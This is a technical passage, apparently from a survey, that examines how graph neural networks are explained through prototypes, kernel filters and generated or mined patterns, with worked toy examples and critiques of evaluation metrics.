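ProtGNN can learn to give the whole graph and the house similar vectors, and its training encourages this. PGIB starts with a smaller gap, but some information from the tail remains because message passing carries it into node 3 before PGIB replaces the tail's vectors.

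PGIB also merges similar prototypes. It starts with seven per class, finds the pairs that respond most alike to the training subgraphs, and removes one prototype from each pair, adding its weights to the other's. Merging improved both fidelity scores on all four molecular properties tested, by 0.01 to 0.05. However, these scores evaluate the selected subgraphs rather than the prototypes. PGIB still draws its prototypes by projection, so the problems with showing a vector as its nearest example remain.

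PGIB's final layer receives the selected subgraph's vector as well as the similarity scores, so the network can classify graphs without using the prototypes. One can test for this by shuffling the similarity scores between graphs and checking whether accuracy falls. If it doesn't, the prototypes don't explain the predictions, even if they look sensible.

### Graph filters and the random walk kernel

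Graph kernels, which compare two graphs, are older than GNNs, and *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel* (2024) identifies their lack of learnable parts as a key challenge. Graph kernel networks address this by making one of the two graphs trainable. *KerGNNs* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2022) calls these trainable graphs graph filters, and uses a kernel to compare each of them with the subgraph induced by a node and its neighbours. The resulting scores form the node's new vector.

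This approach can distinguish some graphs that message passing can't. In the earlier example of two rewired houses, GIN, GCN and GAT give the same output before and after the rewiring. But the top of each roof and its neighbours form a triangle before the rewiring and a path afterwards, and a graph kernel can score the triangle and the path differently.

KerGNN uses the random walk kernel, which counts the walks that two graphs have in common. A walk is a sequence of nodes in which each step follows an edge, and it may return to nodes it has already visited. For an input subgraph $G$ and a filter $H$, the kernel is

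$$K(G,H) = \sum_{p=0}^{P} s^{T} A_\times^{p}\, s$$

The matrix $A_\times$ is the adjacency matrix of the product graph, which has one node for every pair of a node in $G$ and a node in $H$. Two pairs are connected if their nodes in $G$ are connected and their nodes in $H$ are connected. The vector $s$ holds the feature similarity of the two nodes in each pair, and $P$ is the maximum walk length.

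If no node carries a label, every entry of $s$ is 1 and the kernel is easy to calculate by hand. For each length, multiply the number of walks in one graph by the number in the other, then add up the products. A three-node path and a triangle have the following numbers of walks:

| Graph | Length 0 | Length 1 | Length 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-node path | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Triangle | 3 | 6 | 12 |

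For walks of up to two steps, this gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
K(\text{path}, \text{path}) &= 9 + 16 + 36 = 61\\
K(\text{path}, \text{triangle}) &= 9 + 24 + 72 = 105\\
K(\text{triangle}, \text{triangle}) &= 9 + 36 + 144 = 189
\end{aligned}
$$

Denser filters have more walks, so they produce higher responses to every input graph. A three-node path, for example, responds more strongly to a triangle filter than to a path filter, so a high response does not prove a match. Feng and colleagues allow a different weight for each walk length, but no set of positive weights would make the path filter's response higher, because the triangle has at least as many walks of every length.

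For graphs without labels, Feng and colleagues use each node's number of neighbours as its feature. If the filters' nodes get their features the same way, the gap widens, and the response is 244 for the path filter and 840 for the triangle filter. Dividing each kernel value by the square root of the product of the two graphs' kernel values with themselves would put the path filter first, but only by 1 to 0.98 in the unlabelled example.

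The toy graph shows what this means for locating a pattern. These are the responses of each node's neighbourhood, again without labels and for walks of up to two steps:

| Nodes | Neighbourhood | Path filter | Triangle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Triangle with one extra node attached | 152 | 276 |
| 3 | Star with three arms | 108 | 192 |
| 5 | Triangle | 105 | 189 |
| 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 | Three-node path | 61 | 105 |
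| 10 | Single edge | 26 | 42 |

The triangle filter responds more strongly to node 3 than to node 5, although node 5's neighbourhood is a triangle and node 3's contains none. The two filters rank all ten nodes in the same order, and their responses are nearly proportional. A network could probably make the same predictions with either filter, so good accuracy gives little reason to trust the filter's shape.

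Filters with different structures can be interchangeable. For example, a graph in which two nodes are each joined to the same three other nodes has five nodes, six edges and 30 walks of length two, just like the house. If nodes are unlabelled and walks have at most two steps, the two filters give identical responses to every input, even though only the house contains a triangle. Longer walks or informative node features can separate them.

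### Reading a continuous filter

KerGNN stores each filter as a matrix of edge weights and a matrix of node features, both of which can take any values. This makes the network differentiable, so gradient descent can train the filters along with the rest of the network. To draw a trained filter as a readable graph, one has to decide which weights count as edges. Feng and colleagues set negative weights to zero, but this doesn't settle whether weak positive weights count as edges.

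Suppose a filter has three nodes and edge weights of 1, 1 and 0.4. Rounding at 0.5 makes it a path, while keeping every positive weight makes it a triangle:

| Filter | Response to a path | Response to a triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded to a path | 61 | 105 |
| As trained | 75.7 | 132.8 |
| Rounded to a triangle | 105 | 189 |

Neither drawing behaves like the trained filter. To measure how much the difference matters, one can put the rounded filters back into the network and check whether its predictions change.

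Node features are even harder to round, because a trained node may be a mixture of several chemical elements. Only KerGNN's first-layer filters have node features of the same kind as the input. In later layers, the features are the kernel responses from the layer before, so the filter's nodes don't stand for atoms.

When Feng and colleagues drew the filters of a network trained on the 188 molecules of MUTAG, most were rings, some of them joined together. They took this as a sign that carbon rings are important for mutagenicity. The evidence is weak because most molecules in the dataset contain rings, so a ring-shaped filter may only reflect how common rings are. The drawings also show the nodes' relative importance rather than their elements, so we can't tell from them whether the rings are carbon.

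KerGNN can also bypass its filters, much as PGIB can bypass its prototypes. The final layers in Feng and colleagues' model receive both the kernel responses and the sum of the original node features. If the feature is the number of neighbours, this sum is twice the number of edges, which can be enough to separate the classes of BA-2motifs without any filter. Proszewska and Siddharth's tests avoid this shortcut because they leave out node features on artificial graphs.

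### Discrete filters

GKNN avoids rounding by keeping its filters as ordinary graphs throughout training. In *Graph Kernel Neural Networks*, Cosmo, Bronstein and colleagues (2021) require each filter to be connected and limit it to a small number of nodes, six or eight in their main experiments. The method works with any graph kernel, even one with no gradient. For their main results they use the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, which repeatedly relabels each node according to its own label and its neighbours' labels, and counts the labels that two graphs share.

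With two rounds of relabelling, an unlabelled three-node path scores 19 with a filter of the same shape and 12 with a triangle filter, so the correct shape scores higher here. But the kernel still favours larger filters. For example, a five-node path filter would score 26 with the same three-node path.

Since gradient descent can't adjust a discrete graph, Cosmo and colleagues train the filters by trial edits. At each step the procedure picks a random edit to a filter $M$, such as adding an edge, removing one or changing a node label. It then estimates the effect on the loss:

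$$\Delta = \sum_v \frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial x(v)}\,\big(K(M', N(v)) - K(M, N(v))\big)$$

where $M'$ is the edited filter, $N(v)$ is the neighbourhood of node $v$, and $x(v)$ is its response. The procedure keeps the edit if $\Delta$ is zero or negative.

For example, suppose one node's neighbourhood is a triangle and another's is a path. Raising the first node's response by one unit would lower the loss by 0.01, and raising the second's by one unit would increase the loss by 0.01. Adding an edge that turns a path filter into a triangle changes the first response from 12 to 27 and the second from 19 to 12. The estimated change in loss is $-0.15 - 0.07 = -0.22$, so the edit stays.

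Cosmo and colleagues tested whether the filters resemble the patterns that decide the class. They made five datasets, each with a different motif, and trained GKNN to predict whether the motif was present. The filters closely resembled the motifs, apart from a few missing or misplaced edges. This is more direct evidence than KerGNN's rings, because the motif determines the class by construction. But they show only the filter with the strongest response for each motif, and a filter can respond strongly just because it is large.

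For MUTAG they chose filters in a better way. They set each filter's responses to zero and measured how much the loss rose, which shows whether the network depends on that filter. But a response of zero is unusual, because two unlabelled graphs always share some walks or labels. Replacing the responses with their average over the dataset would keep the final layers' input closer to what they received in training.

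Cosmo and colleagues note that training with discrete filters becomes harder when nodes have many possible labels, and that the model is poorly suited to social networks, where even a small neighbourhood can cover most of the graph. According to *Are Graph Attention Networks Able to Model Structural Information?* (2025), a 2024 version of GKNN replaces each discrete filter with a probability distribution over graphs and trains on the expected kernel value. The contrast with KerGNN therefore applies to the 2021 version.

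### From filters to an explanation of one prediction

A set of filters doesn't show which part of a particular input led to the prediction, and some existing explainers can't be used to find out. PGExplainer needs message passing, which graph kernel networks don't use, and GNNExplainer needs a differentiable network, so it can't be applied to GKNN. Proszewska and Siddharth therefore propose SHAPExplainer, which divides the prediction among the filters and then divides each filter's share among the nodes.

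For the division among filters, it uses SHAP values, an application of Shapley values to the inputs of a model. The players are now the filters rather than the nodes. Each filter $i$ gets an importance $\phi_i$, and these add up to the difference between the class's score for this graph and its expected score, $\phi_0$. Let $S_{ji}$ be the response of node $j$'s neighbourhood to filter $i$. If the network adds up the responses, the score of node $j$ is

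$$w_j = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \phi_i\,\frac{S_{ji}}{z_i}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} S_{ji}$$

Each node thus receives a share of a filter's importance in proportion to its response. Take three nodes and two filters with importances of 0.8 and −0.2:

| Node | Response to filter 1 | Response to filter 2 | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.8 × 3/4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 × 1/4 − 0.2 × 2/4 | 0.1 |
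| 3 | 0 | 2 | −0.2 × 2/4 | −0.1 |

The scores add up to 0.6, the same total as the two importances. To get a subgraph, Proszewska and Siddharth apply a softmax function, which makes the scores positive and sum to one, and then their usual cut-off $p$. The three nodes get 0.48, 0.29 and 0.24. With $p$ at 0.1 or 0.2, the explanation includes node 3, even though its original score counted against the predicted class.

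The softmax step also makes the explanation depend on the scale of the network's output. If the final layer multiplied every class score by ten, the predicted classes would stay the same, but the node scores would become 6, 1 and −1. After the softmax, node 1 would have 99% of the total and be the only node in the explanation at every cut-off from 0.1 to 0.9. The scores before the softmax are therefore worth checking too.

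A kernel response describes a whole neighbourhood, but SHAPExplainer assigns it to the node at the centre. In the toy graph, node 4 belongs to the house and node 8 to the tail, but both have a three-node path as their neighbourhood. If the nodes have no labels, any first-layer filter gives both the same score, so no cut-off can separate the house from the tail. Neighbourhoods that extend two edges from each node would distinguish the two nodes. Proszewska and Siddharth's improved kernel network, XGKN, instead ties each response more closely to its node by counting only walks that start there.

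Dividing a filter's importance among nodes in proportion to their responses can also give a node's score the wrong sign. Suppose the final layer is linear and gives a filter a weight of 1 for the predicted class. The filter's importance is then its total response minus the average total over a set of reference graphs. If the average is 10 and the three nodes respond with 3, 1 and 0, the importance is −6 and node 1 gets −4.5. But node 1 matches the filter best, and removing its response would lower the class's score. The importance is negative because the graph lacks other matches, and no node can represent that absence.

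ProtGNN takes the maximum instead of the sum, so all of a prototype's importance goes to the subgraph most similar to it. A node's score is then the sum of the importances of the selected subgraphs that contain it. For example, a node in two such subgraphs, with importances of 0.5 and 0.2, scores 0.7. All nodes in a subgraph get equal credit from it, so SHAPExplainer can't show when only some of them made the subgraph similar to the prototype.

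## Patterns generated or mined from a trained model

Most GNNs have no prototypes or filters to inspect. Researchers can still explain such a network at the model level by generating a graph that it scores highly for a class, or by mining the training graphs of that class for a shared pattern. The generated graph may be impossible, and the mined pattern may be common in the data without affecting the network's prediction.

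We can illustrate both errors by giving the idealised classifier a dataset. Suppose every graph has the same five-node tail. Half the graphs also have a house, as in the toy graph, and the other half have a five-node ring instead. The classifier ignores the tail, so the correct explanation of "house" is still the house alone.

| Pattern | Where it occurs in the data | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
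| The house | Inside half of the graphs | House |
| The house with the tail | As half of the graphs | House |
| Five nodes with all ten pairs joined | Nowhere | House |
| The tail | Inside every graph | No house |

The five fully joined nodes count as a house because they include all six of a house's edges, plus four more. Three of the patterns get the answer "house", so the answer alone can't identify the right one.

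### Adding edges for a reward

For image classifiers, the usual approach is to start from random pixels and adjust them by gradient ascent until the class score is as high as possible. Yuan and colleagues point out in their survey that this doesn't work directly on graphs, because edges are either present or absent. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, use reinforcement learning instead, training a generator by trial and error to find

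$$G^* = \arg\max_G P(f(G) = c)$$

for a chosen class $c$. The generator starts from a single node, such as a carbon atom, and adds one edge at a time, either between two existing nodes or to a new node. The reward for a step that produces the graph $G'$ is

$$R = \Big(p_c(G') - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_1 \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(p_c(G'_i) - \frac{1}{\ell}\Big) + \lambda_2 R_{\text{rules}}$$

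where $p_c$ is the network's probability for the class, $\ell$ is the number of classes, and $G'_1, \dots, G'_m$ are $m$ ways in which the generator might complete the graph. The first term compares the new graph's probability with chance. The second prevents the generator from judging an edge only by its immediate effect, since an edge may be useful only after a ring closes. The third is a penalty for breaking rules, such as giving an atom more bonds than its valency allows. If the total is negative, XGNN takes the edge back.

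XGNN works without gradients but needs a score that rises gradually. The idealised classifier gives an unfinished house a probability of 0, so the first term is −0.5. If a share $q$ of the completions contain a house, the second term is $q - 0.5$ when $\lambda_1$ is 1, as in the experiments. The total is $q - 1$, so XGNN would remove every early edge unless all ten completions contained a house.

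The rules exclude only the impossible graphs that their designers anticipated. For molecules, Yuan and colleagues used valency as their only chemical rule, and they acknowledge that the generated graphs may not be real compounds. In the toy data, the five nodes that are all connected to each other get the highest possible score without breaking the general rules, which limit the number of nodes and forbid double edges.

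### Staying near the average of the class

Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, replace handwritten rules with a comparison to the training data. They maximise

$$L(G) = \phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar\psi_c\big)$$

where $\phi_c$ is the class score before the network converts it to a probability, $\psi(G)$ is the network's vector for the graph, and $\bar\psi_c$ is the average vector of the training graphs in the class. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The second term is meant to prevent high-scoring graphs that look nothing like the data.

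GNNInterpreter learns a probability for every possible edge and node type, rather than a single graph, so that it can use gradient ascent. It draws edge weights with the same formula as PGExplainer, so most are close to 0 or 1 but gradients can still pass through them. Further penalties limit the number of edges and encourage a connected graph. After training, one samples a graph from the probabilities.

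GNNInterpreter samples each edge independently. If it gave each of the six edges in a five-node house a probability of 0.9 and each of the other four node pairs 0.1, only 35% of the samples would be exactly a house. Wang and Shen reply that training adjusts the probabilities together, because the gradients pass through the network's message passing. That helps if the probabilities end up near 0 or 1, but it's worth drawing several samples to check.

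Wang and Shen tested the second term on the mutagenic class of MUTAG. Without it, the generated graphs had a much higher class score but contained no NO₂. They argue that such graphs give little insight into how the network handles real molecules. However, the graphs show that the network can give a very high score without NO₂. The second term hides this weakness, which matters to anyone who expects the network to receive unusual inputs.

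GNNInterpreter can also add parts that the network doesn't use. Suppose the network's vector for a graph has one entry for a house and one for a tail, and the final layer ignores the tail entry. Suppose also that the average vector of the "house" class is (1, 1). A house alone has the vector (1, 0) and a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the average, while a house with a tail has a similarity of 1. GNNInterpreter would therefore add the tail, unless the penalty on edges outweighed the gain.

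The five fully joined nodes might also have the vector (1, 0). The second term could not then distinguish them from a house, because it depends only on the vector the network produces for each graph.

The cosine ignores vector length, so it doesn't discourage repetition either. A graph with two houses and two tails could have the vector (2, 2), whose cosine is still 1, and a higher class score. This may be why one of Wang and Shen's graphs for the mutagenic class contains five NO₂ groups. The graph doesn't show that the network requires five. The penalty on edges limits the repetition.

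### Removing noise from a random graph

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *D4Explainer*, learn what the data look like separately from what the network responds to. They use diffusion, a technique best known from image generators. Starting from a training graph $G_0$, they randomly switch pairs of nodes between joined and unjoined over $T$ steps, until each pair is equally likely to be either. A second network, the denoiser, learns to recover the original graph from a noisy version $G_t$ by minimising

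$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = -\mathbb{E}_{G_0} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big(1 - 2\bar\beta_t + \frac{1}{T}\Big)\, \mathbb{E}_{G_t} \log p_\theta(G_0 \mid G_t)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability the denoiser gives to the original graph, and $\bar\beta_t$ is the chance that a pair has switched by step $t$. (Chen and colleagues say the weights favour the noisier graphs, but because $\bar\beta_t$ rises from 0 to 1/2, the formula as printed gives those graphs the least weight.)

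The GNN being explained plays no part in this training. It comes in only when D4Explainer generates an explanation:

1. Draw a random graph with a chosen number of nodes, joining each pair with probability 1/2.
2. Have the denoiser propose a set of clean graphs.
3. Keep the one to which the GNN gives the highest probability for the class.
4. Add slightly less noise than before, and repeat from step 2.

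Chen and colleagues recommend at least 20 proposals per step and 50 steps, so the GNN runs at least 1,000 times. The denoiser has the same purpose as the second term in GNNInterpreter. Because the GNN only scores graphs that the denoiser proposes, a strange graph with a high score is unlikely to appear. The method could also work with the idealised classifier, because a denoiser trained on the toy data would soon propose a graph with a house.

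But a denoiser trained on the toy data would also restore the tail, which every training graph has. The classifier gives the house the same probability with or without the tail, so the selection step would not remove it. A five-node explanation would have no room for the tail, but the denoiser has never been trained on graphs that small. For real molecules, Chen and colleagues also generated explanations smaller than most of the training graphs, with only six to eight nodes, and it is hard to guarantee that graphs of that size resemble the much larger ones in the data. The diffusion also covers only edges, and they leave node features to future work.

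### Finding a subgraph shared by a class

PAGE assumes that the training set already contains the pattern it is looking for. Shin and colleagues cluster the network's vectors for all the graphs it assigns to a class, then select the graphs nearest the centre of each cluster. In their experiments they use two clusters and three graphs from each.

PAGE then looks for nodes that match across the three graphs. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the network's vectors for one node from each graph, their matching score is based on

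$$s(v_1, v_2, v_3) = \sum_d v_{1d}\, v_{2d}\, v_{3d}$$

where $d$ runs over the entries of the vectors. Starting from a triple with a high score, PAGE repeatedly adds the best-matching triple among the neighbours. This gives one subgraph in each of the three graphs. PAGE runs the network on all three and keeps the one with the highest probability for the class. It repeats the search from five starting points and returns the best result.

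The score is quick to compute but only roughly measures similarity. Three identical vectors (1, 1) score 2, while the different vectors (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) score 12. PAGE reduces this problem by normalising the scores, and it can also skip triples whose node features differ. In Shin and colleagues' artificial datasets, the features show whether a node belongs to the motif, so skipping these triples makes the search much easier than it would be on BA-2motifs.

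In the toy data, the tail's nodes match across the three graphs as perfectly as the house's nodes do. If the size limit allows it, PAGE can return the house with the tail, because the classifier gives the two together the same probability as the house alone. It would not return the tail alone as the pattern for "house", because the tail's probability for that class is 0. But the tail has the highest possible probability for "no house", so PAGE could return it as the pattern for that class, even though it occurs in every graph of both classes and has no effect on the answer.

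One can remove surplus parts by deleting nodes and edges one at a time, as long as the predicted class remains "house". On the toy data, this reduces both the house with the tail and the five fully connected nodes to a house. Pruning is riskier with a trained network because it produces small graphs on which the output may be unreliable.

The clusters can also reflect differences in the data that don't affect the class. In one of Shin and colleagues' datasets, graphs of the same class have either one house or two, and the network's vectors for them form separate clusters. PAGE returns one pattern with a single house and another with two. Both describe the data correctly, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that the network sometimes needs two houses.

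### From subgraphs to a logical rule

GLGExplainer, which Azzolin and colleagues published with BAMultiShapes, produces a rule instead of a drawing. It starts by running PGExplainer on every graph. For BAMultiShapes, Azzolin and colleagues sort each graph's edge scores from highest to lowest and keep only the edges before the first drop of at least 40% from one score to the next, so they don't need to know the motif's size. Each connected piece that remains counts as a separate subgraph.

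A small GNN turns each piece into a vector and assigns it to the nearest of a few learned prototypes, using the same similarity formula as ProtGNN. Each input graph thus becomes a list of which prototypes are present and which are absent. A further network learns to predict the explained GNN's answers from these lists, in a form from which one can read off a logical formula. The training objective is

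$$L = L_{\text{surr}} + \lambda_1 L_{R1} + \lambda_2 L_{R2}$$

The first term penalises disagreement with the GNN being explained. The second prevents prototypes that resemble none of the pieces, and the third prevents pieces that resemble none of the prototypes.

Because the formula imitates the GNN's predictions rather than the dataset's labels, it can reveal the GNN's mistakes. On BAMultiShapes, it placed graphs with all three motifs in class 1, as the faulty GCN did. But the lists record only whether a prototype is present, so the formula can't distinguish one house motif from two.

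The objective does not require pieces with the same prototype to have the same shape. On BAMultiShapes, the pieces assigned to one prototype contained at least two motifs, which occur together almost only in class 1. Azzolin and colleagues had to rewrite that prototype as combinations of motifs to make the formula readable.

The formula also depends on the quality of PGExplainer's subgraphs. Suppose PGExplainer marked the tail in every toy graph with a house and the ring in every other graph. GLGExplainer could then learn the rule "house if there is a tail". This rule would match every prediction when applied to the marked pieces, but it would be useless on whole graphs, since they all have a tail. The error would not lower the formula's agreement with the GNN, which Azzolin and colleagues suggest as a measure of subgraph quality. One can catch it by searching for the rule's motifs in whole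 graphs.

### Representative nodes and rules in words

In large real networks, the same subgraph seldom occurs twice. *GnnXemplar* gives the example of citation and financial networks, where nodes have hundreds of features and may have thousands of other nodes within two steps. Exact matching is then slow and finds few repeated patterns, and a drawing of the result would be unreadable. The method therefore looks for nodes to which the graph neural network assigns similar vectors, and describes in words what those nodes have in common. It explains predictions about nodes rather than whole graphs.

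GnnXemplar begins by choosing representative nodes, called exemplars. A node $v$ represents a node $u$ if the network puts both in the same class and $v$ is among the $k$ nodes of that class whose vectors are nearest to $u$'s. The aim is to represent as many nodes as possible with a fixed number of exemplars. Finding the best set is impractical, but repeatedly adding the node that represents the most new nodes reaches at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Estimating the share of nodes that each node represents from a random sample saves time. For any given node, a sample of 775 is enough to get within 0.1 of the true share with 95% confidence, however large the graph is.

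A large language model then writes a rule for each exemplar as a short program. It receives summaries of nodes that the exemplar does and doesn't represent, tests the program on them, and revises it based on the errors. Finally, it translates the program into words. A node fits the class if it satisfies at least one exemplar's rule.

The nodes that the exemplar doesn't represent help prevent the kind of error that PAGE can make with the tail, because a rule that is true of every node would fail on them. They don't help if a pattern that the classifier doesn't use happens to correlate with the class. If all houses in the toy data had long tails and all rings had short ones, "has a long tail" would be a perfect rule even if the classifier didn't use tail length.

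The summaries include the network's own predictions for neighbouring nodes. In a dataset of users of a question-and-answer site, inactive users mostly have active neighbours, but the rule for the inactive class described inactive neighbours. The rule matched the network's predictions, which wrongly labelled the neighbours as inactive too, so it helped to diagnose the network's errors. However, the network doesn't receive these predictions as input, so a rule based on them can describe its behaviour accurately without showing how it reached its answer.

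### Graphs that change over time

*DGPExplainer* (Hu, Fan and Li, 2026) extended mined prototypes to networks that classify a sequence of graphs, such as brain scans taken at regular intervals. The order of the patterns can affect the class. In the paper's artificial dataset, a wheel followed by a house and then a grid belongs to a different class from a wheel followed by a grid and then a house.

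DGPExplainer extracts important subgraphs at each time point and assigns them to prototypes, much as GLGExplainer does. It then represents each sequence of graphs by listing the prototypes present at each time point. Another model learns which of these prototype sequences are typical of each class and generates new ones. For each class, DGPExplainer returns the generated sequence that the network being explained assigns most clearly to that class.

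For comparison, Hu and colleagues adapted XGNN to the same task. For one class, XGNN produced an empty graph, because the network gave that class its highest probability when the input was empty. DGPExplainer avoids this by using only subgraphs from the data. But Hu and colleagues warn that prototypes extracted after training may be artefacts of the extraction method rather than part of the model's decision process. Choosing the final sequence by the network's prediction doesn't rule this out, since a sequence can lead to the right prediction and still contain parts that don't affect it.

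## Judging a learned pattern

A network can assign a pattern to the right class even when the pattern misdescribes the network, as the house with a tail does for the idealised classifier. No single test catches every such error, so several are needed. Checking the class score comes first because it takes only one run of the network. Building new graphs to try to refute the pattern comes last because it takes the most work.

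### The class score

A pattern's class score is the probability that the network gives to the pattern's class when the input is the pattern alone. A low score is a reason to doubt the pattern, although a trained network can be unreliable on graphs much smaller than those it learned from. A high score means little without the scores of other graphs for comparison. Wang and Shen averaged the scores of 1,000 generated graphs for each class and the scores of 1,000 random graphs of average size. The table gives their results for MUTAG and for an artificial dataset in which the class depends on whether a graph contains a cycle.

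| Class | GNNInterpreter | XGNN | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.07 |
| Non-mutagenic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Cyclic | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Acyclic | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

A high score is informative for the mutagenic class because random graphs score so low, but less so for the non-mutagenic class, where almost any graph scores high. Wang and Shen found no special pattern in the graph they generated for the non-mutagenic class, and concluded that the network predicts "non-mutagenic" unless it finds evidence of mutagenicity. On the cycle data, XGNN never generated a graph with more than two nodes, yet its graphs scored 0.93 for the acyclic class.

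The average score can also be high when some graphs fail. In Motif, another artificial dataset, GNNInterpreter's graphs for the house class had an average score of 0.918 and a standard deviation of 0.268. The scores are probabilities, so with that average their standard deviation can't exceed 0.274. Nearly all the graphs must therefore have scored close to 1 or 0, with roughly one in twelve close to 0. The drawings in the paper show only graphs that scored 1.

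A pattern with a high score may even belong to the wrong class. One of Wang and Shen's datasets has a class of graphs in which the two end nodes of each edge determine its colour. The generated graphs for this class scored 0.97 on average, but the one in the drawing breaks the colour rule. That graph may still describe the network correctly, because the network, though 99.6% accurate, may accept a few wrongly coloured edges.

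### Confident patterns and typical patterns

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GNNAnatomy*, object to judging patterns by the class score alone. Explainers that maximise this score favour whatever the network has learned well, so the pattern may not apply to graphs that the network has only partly learned, which get lower probabilities. They also argue that one pattern seldom covers a class whose graphs differ in structure, and that people trust patterns without testing them enough. Most papers report only the class score, which measures neither sufficiency nor necessity.

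Their own method counts how often each of 29 small shapes, with three to five nodes, occurs in each real graph. It then trains a one-layer model to reproduce the GNN's probabilities from these frequencies, and explains each class by the shape that contributes most to that class in the model.

The strongest evidence concerns variety within a class. Reddit-Binary contains 2,000 graphs of online threads, labelled as either discussions or question-and-answer threads. Some discussion graphs branch heavily, while others centre on a few nodes and branch little. A star with an extra branch best separated the branching discussions from the question-and-answer threads. For the centralised discussions, the most useful shape was the one typical of question-and-answer threads. However, Lu and colleagues selected these groups by hand on a map of the dataset, so another user might divide the class differently.

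The evidence that patterns a network classifies with high confidence are unrepresentative is weaker. *GNNAnatomy* compares its patterns with drawings from the XGNN and GNNInterpreter papers, which explained different networks. On MUTAG, the GCN in the GNNInterpreter paper received the element of each atom, while the GCN in *GNNAnatomy* received only the graph structure, so the patterns for the two networks could differ and both be correct.

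Lu and colleagues test whether a pattern is sufficient by deleting edges outside every copy of it, and whether it is necessary by deleting edges inside the copies. In each test they measure how much the network's probability changes. They report that each of their patterns is sufficient or necessary. Passing only one of the two tests is easy, since every fragment of a graph is sufficient for the idealised classifier's answer "no house".

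Their result on BA-2motifs shows how a class score can mislead. A triangle was enough for their GCN to predict the house class, and the GCN seemed to classify graphs without a triangle as ring graphs. This network would probably give a whole house a high class score, because a house contains a triangle. But showing the whole house as the learned pattern would wrongly suggest that the network also needs the square.

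### Coverage and rule fidelity

Coverage is the share of a class's graphs that contain the pattern. A pattern can have a perfect class score and no coverage, as the five fully joined nodes do for the idealised classifier. It can also have full coverage and explain nothing, as the tail does in the toy dataset from the discussion of generated patterns.

Rule fidelity reveals this error. It measures how often the network's predictions agree with a rule based on the pattern, such as "house if the graph contains the tail". The tail rule agrees on only half of the toy graphs, because the graphs with a ring also have tails. Ideally, one measures rule fidelity on graphs that were not used to find the pattern.

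*GnnXemplar* uses both measures for predictions about nodes, but it defines coverage as the share of training nodes that the exemplars represent, which depends on the network's vectors. A node can be close to an exemplar without satisfying the rule written for that exemplar, so high coverage of this kind doesn't guarantee a good rule.

The rules in *GnnXemplar* agreed with the network on 78% to 93% of test nodes across eight datasets. Three earlier methods reached between 22% and 56%, and often produced no usable rule because they ran out of memory or couldn't match patterns with continuous node features. The comparison favours *GnnXemplar* because the earlier methods were designed to explain predictions about whole graphs, so the study had to treat each node's neighbourhood as a graph. GNNInterpreter and GCNeuron, a method that explains hidden units, don't produce rules, so the study made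 rules by joining their patterns with "or".

A fidelity score also needs a baseline. On Questions, a dataset of users from a question-and-answer site, the rules agreed with the network on 92% of nodes. But most of these users are active, so a rule that labeled every user active might do nearly as well. Precision and recall for each class, which *GnnXemplar* also reports, show whether a rule finds the rarer class.

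People's preferences are a poor substitute for these measures. In the same study, 60 participants each compared a written explanation with a drawing five times, and they preferred the text in 200 of the 300 comparisons. The text's lead was smallest, at 36 to 24, against a drawing that the researchers had chosen because it was small and simple. Participants didn't have to predict the network's behaviour, so the survey doesn't show which form they understood better.

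### Testing a pattern on many networks

Shin and colleagues evaluated PAGE and XGNN with two measures that require more than one network. For consistency, they trained 25 or 64 networks per dataset, with layers of different sizes, and took the standard deviation of the probabilities these networks gave to the patterns, where lower is better. For faithfulness, they trained networks on data with 0% to 50% of the labels wrong, then used Kendall's tau to measure whether more accurate networks gave the patterns higher probabilities. Tau is 1 if ranking the networks by accuracy and by probability gives the same order, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

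| Dataset | Consistency, PAGE | Consistency, XGNN | Faithfulness, PAGE | Faithfulness, XGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-house (artificial) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.73 | −0.40 |
| BA-grid (artificial) | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.56 | −0.16 |
| Solubility (molecules) | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Benzene (molecules) | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| MNIST-sp (digits) | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

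XGNN got its best consistency score on the digits, where its patterns failed. Almost all the networks gave them a probability near zero, so the probabilities varied little. A consistency score is therefore useful only alongside the average probability. The measure also favors PAGE, which selects its patterns by class probability, because probabilities close to 1 have little room to vary either. Since the measure compares probabilities rather than shapes, it can't show whether PAGE would find the same pattern in every network.

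A more basic problem with the faithfulness measure is that an explainer that described every network perfectly, including the bad ones, would get a tau of about zero. For each network, it would find a pattern that the network scored highly, so the probabilities wouldn't rise with accuracy. A high tau shows that well-trained networks give the pattern a higher probability than badly trained ones do, which is stronger evidence that the pattern matches the task than that it describes a particular network.

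Some of the positive values are also close to chance. The share of wrong labels ranged from 0% to 50% in steps of 5%, which gives 11 levels. If there was one network per level, a tau of 0.24 on Benzene means that 34 of the 55 pairs of networks were in the expected order. A random ranking would do at least that well about one time in six.

Shin and colleagues also ran GNNExplainer on PAGE's patterns to find out which nodes mattered. It assigned 85% of the importance to nodes in the known answer on BA-house and 70% on Benzene. These shares were only 5% and 2% higher, in relative terms, than for an untrained network, so they mostly reflect what the patterns contain. Multiplying each input by its gradient gave a clearer result on BA-house, where the share rose from about 35% before training to 91% after, but on Benzene the share fell slightly.

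### Distance from a known pattern

If a dataset's makers planted its motifs, one can compare a learned pattern with them using graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into another. Each change adds, removes or relabels a node or an edge. Deleting the edge 1-2 turns the house into a five-node ring, so the distance between them is 1.

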